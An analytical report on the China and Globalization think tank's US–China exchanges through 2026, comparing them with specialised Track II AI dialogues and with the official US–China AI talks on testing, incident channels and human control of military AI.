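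Froman spoke again and this time discussed export controls directly. He said that China might see them as the United States turning economic interdependence into a weapon. Americans had seen Beijing do the same when it showed that it could require licenses worldwide for exports of critical minerals. Now that both governments had used such tools, each was trying to depend less on the other, and Froman wondered whether 2025 had been the peak of globalization. Thomas Friedman had hoped in 2021 that interdependence would improve political relations, but on Froman's account the two governments had instead learned how much damage they could do to each other.

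Wang replied that both sides needed to get past the perception that the other was restricting and sanctioning them. This was an odd description, because each side was in fact restricting the other, and Froman had just listed the measures.

Wang had asked a more useful question in his opening remarks, which was how to keep critical minerals and technologies from setting off conflict. He suggested early warnings of risk, or bringing the two countries' rules closer together. Warnings could in principle cover chips. One government might, for example, tell the other about a new control before announcing it, so that companies had time to adjust and officials could explain its limits. But Wang raised the idea in a single phrase, as a question for the group, and did not mention AI or say who would warn whom.

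Allison now put the chance of war over the next generation at about 75 percent, the same as the share of his historical cases that ended in war. He was still optimistic about 2026, noting that Trump's new security and defense strategies did not describe the relationship as a great-power competition, and that Trump had assigned preparations for the year's summits to the Treasury secretary rather than to diplomats or security officials. Allison thought the main discovery of 2025 was how much economic pain the two countries could cause each other. If so, the two governments had learned restraint mostly from that pain, which does little to support the case for dialogue.

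### The April 2026 trip

In April CCG spent nearly ten days in the United States. It visited think tanks, organizations and experts "from across the American political and policy spectrum", according to Pekingnology's *Prospects for China-U.S. relations and Insights from Recent Visit to U.S*, which carried CCG's announcement of a later event. The announcement names none of the hosts, but a journalist reported what Wang said at one stop, the Semafor World Economy summit in Washington, a gathering of chief executives.

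Wang talked mostly about investment, as he had in Munich the year before. He told the audience that large Chinese investments could benefit the United States in the long run, as Japanese ones had in the 1980s and 1990s, according to Semafor's *Trump-Xi summit could see more Chinese investment in US, China expert predicts*, which does not mention AI. American and Chinese officials had discussed setting up a joint board of investment before Trump's planned May visit to Beijing. Wang called the board a "brilliant idea" but admitted it needed more consensus. The top US trade official had said the week before that the relationship was not ready for it.

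It uses two short sentences to describe Wang as an adviser to several Chinese government bodies and mention Semafor's past partnership with CCG. The partnership's critics had wanted this kind of disclosure.

Donald Lewis, a non-resident fellow at CCG, did comment on AI that month. He saw "very substantial prospects" for China and the United States to collaborate on AI development over the next several years, and thought the structural foundations were already in place. World Internet Conference (2026), a page from a Beijing-based internet organization, quoted Lewis alongside researchers who expected leading laboratories in both countries to advance in parallel, with neither side likely to gain a decisive edge. The researchers thought this made early coordination more urgent.

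That reasoning is plausible, since a government that expects to win a race outright has little reason to accept limits, while one that expects a long contest between near-equals has more to gain from rules that bind both. But it depends on the forecast being right and on each government believing it. Officials who think export controls can keep China well behind will draw the opposite conclusion. Lewis also made the prediction as an individual scholar, and it was not a CCG proposal for how the collaboration would work.

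### The 12th China and Globalization Forum

CCG held its next annual forum in Beijing on April 26. The advance program, published in The East is Read's *Register Now for the 12th China and Globalization Forum*, listed a US–China session on "Dialogue and Cooperation in Technology, Trade, and Climate". The session took place under the title "China–U.S. Relations: From Engagement to Rivalry", according to the website of Kishore Mahbubani, a former Singaporean ambassador who took part. The new title didn't mention technology, though the speakers may still have discussed it.

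Thirteen people took part. The former American officials were Shirk and David Meale. Meale had been deputy chief of mission at the US embassy in Beijing and now leads the China practice at the consultancy Eurasia Group. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Steve Orlins of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations also took part. The Chinese side included Zhu Hong, a former commercial envoy in Washington.

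Two participants came from organizations that work on technology policy. Steven Kelly is chief trust officer of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank that studies how new technologies, including AI, affect national security. Zhang Xiaoyan is a vice president of the China Center for Information Industry Development, a research body under China's industry ministry, and had also been on CCG's guest list in Munich that February. The two could have usefully discussed AI risks or chips, but no record of what either said has been found.

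Another confirmed guest on the program was Renata Dwan of the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Geneva organization that works on international AI governance. She does not appear among the participants in the US–China session or among the speakers Kishore Mahbubani's website lists for the opening roundtable, but she may have attended another part of the forum. Da Wei, who directs the security-studies center at Tsinghua, took part in the opening roundtable. He had travelled to New York in February for a separate, more formal dialogue.

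Shirk's remarks are the best recorded of any American's at the forum. She argued that countries should revive Asia's regional institutions, such as the APEC economic forum, instead of creating new ones. She said global bodies often stall when great powers quarrel, while regional ones let neighbors discuss shared concerns with less confrontation. She added that a rising China could reassure smaller countries by taking part in regional bodies. She recommended Track 1.5 dialogues, confidence-building measures and regular consultations (Zhang, 2026, *Former US official urges revival of Asia-Pacific regional institutions*).

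Shirk founded the Northeast Asia Cooperation Dialogue, an unofficial forum on security, so she had a good basis for this advice. Her proposal concerned institutions in general, and the report of her speech does not mention AI. The regular consultation she described could suit AI, because the technology changes too quickly for a single meeting to settle much. The countries with the most advanced AI companies would still have to attend and be willing to discuss those companies.

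### From the May luncheon to late 2026

CCG scheduled a lunch at its Beijing headquarters for May 6 to share what it had learned on the April trip. Wang was to speak with Simon, who had by then joined the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favors military restraint, and with Lu Xiang, an expert on American politics and trade at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. In its announcement, CCG promised a grounded account of the mood in Washington and of "what has changed — and what has not". The meeting was closed to the public, but people could pay to register, which made it more like a briefing than a negotiation. No readout has been found, so there is no public account of what CCG heard from the think tanks it visited in April.

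Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). It is the only agreement between governments on AI in these two years that touches on the subjects CCG's guests had raised. No CCG paper has turned up that proposes what the new dialogue should cover.

CCG's known activities for the rest of the year were mostly public. According to The East is Read's *CCG shares Global Solutions Summit Report on the 2026 T20 U.S. Process*, Wang joined the advisory council of the American-run Think20 process for 2026, in which think tanks make recommendations to the G20 group of large economies. On October 13 CCG launched a book by David Blair on China's development. It then invited readers to a roundtable on the Chinese edition of a book about universities by the Harvard historian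 William Kirby. Reletter's *CCG Update*, a directory page for CCG's newsletter, lists both events and a roundup of Wang's interviews about the APEC summit in Shenzhen. No further CCG delegation to the United States in 2026 has been found.

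## What the exchanges achieved, compared with specialised AI dialogues

An unofficial channel can have four kinds of result. The easiest to achieve is contact: people in the two countries keep meeting when their governments are barely speaking. Guest lists and repeat visits are enough to prove it. Better understanding is harder to prove, because a transcript shows that people explained their views but not that anyone understood them. The best evidence is a participant who later describes the other side differently.

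A joint text is harder to produce because both delegations must agree on the wording, but anyone can check that it exists. A change in policy matters most and is the hardest to trace to a dialogue. The evidence might be a memo to a ministry describing an idea from the meeting, or an official's account of where the idea came from.

CCG's exchanges clearly established contact, and some participants, such as Graham Allison, Michael Froman and Colin Bradford, took part in more than one event. In CCG's transcripts, people explain their views at length, but there is little sign that anyone changed their mind. No joint text from its American exchanges has turned up. The only evidence of an effect on policy is testimony from Michael Pillsbury and Lü Xiang that CCG's contacts helped with the first-phase trade agreement, which was not about AI. Outside studies of CCG, such as the one by MERICS, mainly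 examine its independence, and none of those described here evaluates what its American exchanges achieved.

Influence is especially hard to trace when meetings are off the record. Suppose an American scholar suggests to a retired Chinese general that the two governments set up a phone line for AI emergencies. The general mentions it to a friend in a ministry, who puts it in a memo without naming the scholar, and a year later the governments agree to create one. Officials on both sides read about the same accidents, so they might equally have thought of it themselves. The public record would look the same either way, so an outsider couldn't tell whether the meeting had any influence.

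### Brookings and Tsinghua

The Brookings Institution and CISS, the security-studies center at Tsinghua University, run a dialogue on AI and international security, a much narrower subject than CCG's dialogues cover. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays by the center's AI researchers, reports that the dialogue began in October 2019 and had held 14 rounds by June 2026. Because the same two institutions keep meeting, participants can return to questions left open at the previous round.

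Each side has released research reports from the project and three reports on AI terminology. That is more than CCG has published on the subject, although releasing research is a smaller commitment than signing joint recommendations. Xiao Qian, the center's deputy director, writes that Track II talks between the two countries have covered loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, biological risks and ways to build confidence. She has found that many experts on both sides have similar worries, whatever their politics.

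Two American participants, the former US officials Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman, described the dialogue in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast they recorded at a UN conference where Edelman had just appeared on stage with Xiao. Edelman said the dialogue rested on mutual interest rather than trust. He said its purpose was to find where the two countries' policies might overlap, while leaving both governments free to deny any connection with the result. Hass said progress was "very jagged", with some meetings that seemed to achieve nothing and then sudden improvements.

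Neither of them named a policy that the dialogue had changed. Their modesty makes the rest of their account easier to believe, but it also means the public evidence supports only claims of contact and better understanding. Outsiders also know less about what people said in these 14 rounds than about CCG's October 2023 forum, which has a full transcript but touched on AI only briefly.

### The digital economy dialogue

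The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and its Chinese partner, the China-U.S. Green Fund, produce a joint text in their dialogue on the digital economy. The eighth round took place in Beijing on October 28–31, 2025. The participants, former officials and experts from universities, think tanks and industry, spoke off the record and then released the National Committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025), which sets out what the two delegations agreed on without attributing remarks to individual speakers. CCG, by contrast, usually publishes each speaker's remarks but no agreed conclusions.

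On AI, the participants recommended that the two governments:

- agree not to launch cyberattacks on each other's AI data centers or critical infrastructure
- start talks on AI safety and security, with a focus on testing methods that work in both countries
- set up a high-level dialogue on "loss of control" among leading AI companies and safety experts, protected from the ups and downs of the relationship
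- promote "red lines" for AI safety at the United Nations and elsewhere, and bring in countries such as Britain, Canada and Singapore

They also explained that the Chinese word *anquan* can mean both "safety" and "security", and doesn't neatly match what Americans mean by "AI security", which centers on weapons of mass destruction, cyber operations and loss of control. Two delegations could therefore accept the same agenda item and arrive prepared to discuss different things. A shared glossary, of the sort Brookings and Tsinghua have worked on, could prevent that.

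The participants expected Washington to keep restricting the most advanced chips, but they wanted both governments to replace broad restrictions with permits for uses that don't affect national security. A joint technical group would clarify the licensing criteria and work out how companies could get off the control lists. The proposal is weakest in distinguishing between uses, because the same chip can train a medical model or a military one, and an export official in Washington may be unable to tell which it will be. The participants suggested using technology to trace supply chains, which would help show where a chip went but not necessarily how its owner used it.

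Both delegations were willing to discuss costs to their own countries. The Americans recognized that China's limits on rare earths, minerals used in electronics and weapons, affected US chip and defense companies, and the Chinese acknowledged that the limits could lose China market share. At CCG's 2023 forum, a German editor had complained of hearing no self-criticism from the Chinese speakers. Privacy may explain the difference, but the smaller group and narrower subject may also explain it.

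The participants described Track II as "often serving as the only functioning venue for substantive exchange" on these issues. That was plausible for AI, since the governments had not held official talks on it for well over a year, but less so for trade, since Trump and Xi met in South Korea on the last day of the dialogue.

### The Track 1.5 meeting of August 2026

American delegates to another series had more visible access to China's leadership. On August 24, 2026, they met Wang Huning, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group that leads the Communist Party. Xinhua's *China's top political advisor meets U.S. delegates* (2026) describes the meeting as part of the third China–US Track 1.5 Dialogue.

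According to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026), which summarizes a report by China's state broadcaster, the participants included Chinese government agencies, local authorities and think tanks. The American participants included the Asia Society, CCG's partner for a session at its 2025 forum. The series began in 2023, and the agenda included possible cooperation on AI.

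When officials attend, a good proposal can reach someone able to act on it much faster than it could from a university seminar. But a formal meeting with a senior leader is a poor place to test an unfinished idea. In Xinhua's account, the Americans spoke of guarding against risks from AI, while Wang Huning called on both sides to carry out what Trump and Xi had agreed in May, without mentioning AI. Both reports rely on Chinese state media, so the public record of this meeting, like that of many CCG meetings, comes from only one side.

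### The official talks on AI

The two governments held their first official AI talks in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The two teams had different purposes, according to the Geopolitechs newsletter article *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Foreign Ministry's North America department led the Chinese team, and China seemed to see the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American team, which concentrated on risk and misuse. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about export controls. The talks ended without a joint statement or any specific project.

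No second round followed the Geneva meeting for more than two years. Hass called the meeting "shambolic" and blamed a lack of diplomatic preparation, which left the two sides with different expectations of the agenda. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026) pointed out that Foreign Ministry bureaucrats, not technical experts, led the Chinese delegation. Geopolitechs adds that the Trump administration was lukewarm about safety talks after it took office, and that negotiations centered on chips. An unofficial dialogue could have helped with the preparation, but it could do little about a government's reluctance to talk.

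Trump visited Beijing on May 13–15, 2026. On May 19, China's Foreign Ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as CGTN's *China and US agree to launch intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", a term that covers terrorists and criminal groups. He thought they could start within four to eight weeks, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter on AI safety in China. Trump sounded less committed, telling Fox News that it was hard to agree on guardrails "when we are competing with each other", though he also said he wanted some.

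The talks fell behind Bessent's timetable. In early September, Xiao still wrote that the two countries had gone more than two years without an official conversation about AI, and that Beijing had not publicly said what it wanted from one. By September 24, a first session had taken place in the United States as part of the regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Chinese Commerce Ministry's announcement gave no details of the discussion.

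During Xi's visit to Washington that week, the two governments agreed to hold another round in November and to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, but analysts told the network that the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

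Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military action by itself (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). No report has been found that the November round of the AI dialogue took place. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

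### Who gets the credit

The most common explanation for the 2026 talks is a new AI model. In April the American company Anthropic announced Mythos, which it considered too great a cybersecurity risk to release to the public. ChinaFile's editors wrote that Mythos "seems to have spooked officials" into opening talks with China. Bessent's remarks are consistent with this. In one interview he mentioned the model's sudden jump in ability and said the two countries would discuss guardrails, but he didn't say that one had caused the other.

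Some writers do credit talks between the two countries with an earlier agreement, in which Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The newsletter on Chinese AI safety traces this to the Geneva meeting. Susan Thornton, writing in the National Committee on American Foreign Policy's *U.S.-China Next Generation Working Group* (2026), says that "initial discussions" about AI and nuclear attack produced the statement, but doesn't specify whether they were official or unofficial. None of these accounts credits CCG or names any other unofficial channel.

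Several official steps resemble what unofficial participants had proposed. In May 2026, Sun Chenghao of CISS suggested extending the rule on human control from nuclear weapons to other strategic systems, and in November Bessent announced an agreement that covered major military action in general. Xiao had called for a way to communicate about AI incidents before the governments agreed to create one.

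The closest match is between the 2025 text of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which called for talks on testing methods, and remarks Bessent made at the National Committee on November 10, 2026. He said the two governments expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Straits Times report that ChinaTechNews.com reposted.

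Giving a speech at an organization doesn't show that the speaker took advice from it, and the ideas were not unique to these dialogues. Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, had also called in May for incident reporting, crisis communication and exchanges on how to evaluate models. So many people were recommending the same things that even an official who took an idea from an expert might not remember which expert.

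On chip policy, participants in the digital economy dialogue had asked for narrower controls, and Xiao had advised both governments not to impose new technology restrictions just before a dialogue. But on November 16, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers. The experts may have contributed on testing and incident channels, but they didn't persuade the US government on chips, the issue that matters most to Chinese AI companies.

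Amanda Hsiao of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing in the same collection as Thornton, attributes the truce to the economic pain that each government now knows the other can inflict. She thinks both are using the calm to prepare for the next round of competition. Allison made a similar argument to CCG's guests in Munich. If they are right, unofficial dialogue played only a small part in the truce.

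### The argument over Track II

Edelman argued that Track II is useful because people in government don't have time to spend a hundred hours discussing every question or write a fifty-page study of it. They depend on outside experts, he said, to suggest directions, some of them more creative than officials would come up with. Governments can then use the ideas or ignore them. Sun argues that scholars and retired officers can keep talking when officials can't, and can build an expert consensus that later supports official talks.

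Hass said he had heard skepticism about Track II both in government and since leaving it. The simplest objection is that private citizens can't commit anyone. Edelman accepts this and says a Track II dialogue can never have more access than an official one, so its participants should hope to contribute better ideas. Froman made a more damaging complaint at CCG's Munich lunch, that even talks among officials had failed to change China's economic policy. But the AI dialogues have more modest aims, such as agreeing on definitions or whom to call after an accident, so his experience is weaker evidence against them.

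The ChinaFile contributor described a harsher view, held by unnamed critics, that Beijing has a history of dissembling in military and arms control talks and will use discussions of AI as cover for complaints about export controls. The contributor allowed that this might be true, but replied that China had become more attentive to AI risks and that the 2024 nuclear statement showed limited agreements were possible. The reply is reasonable, although the statement required little of either government and neither can easily check whether the other is keeping to it. The critics were referring to official talks, but their objection also applies to unofficial ones if Chinese participants have to repeat the official line, as some scholars complained at CCG's 2023 seminar.

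Xiao, who supports these dialogues, concedes that experts are already discussing many of the technical questions and that the main obstacles are political. Her concession seems more important than the points above. If she is right, another round among specialists will improve the proposals without making either government more willing to adopt them. Edelman could answer that governments can suddenly become willing, as they did in May 2026, and then need something already prepared. Hass's account of Geneva supports that answer.

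A broad forum might also help with political obstacles in ways a technical one can't. CCG brings together former trade negotiators, ambassadors and business groups, who know what Washington and Beijing might accept. To be useful on AI, it would have to ask them about specific proposals, such as early warning of new chip controls, and give them more than a few minutes to answer.
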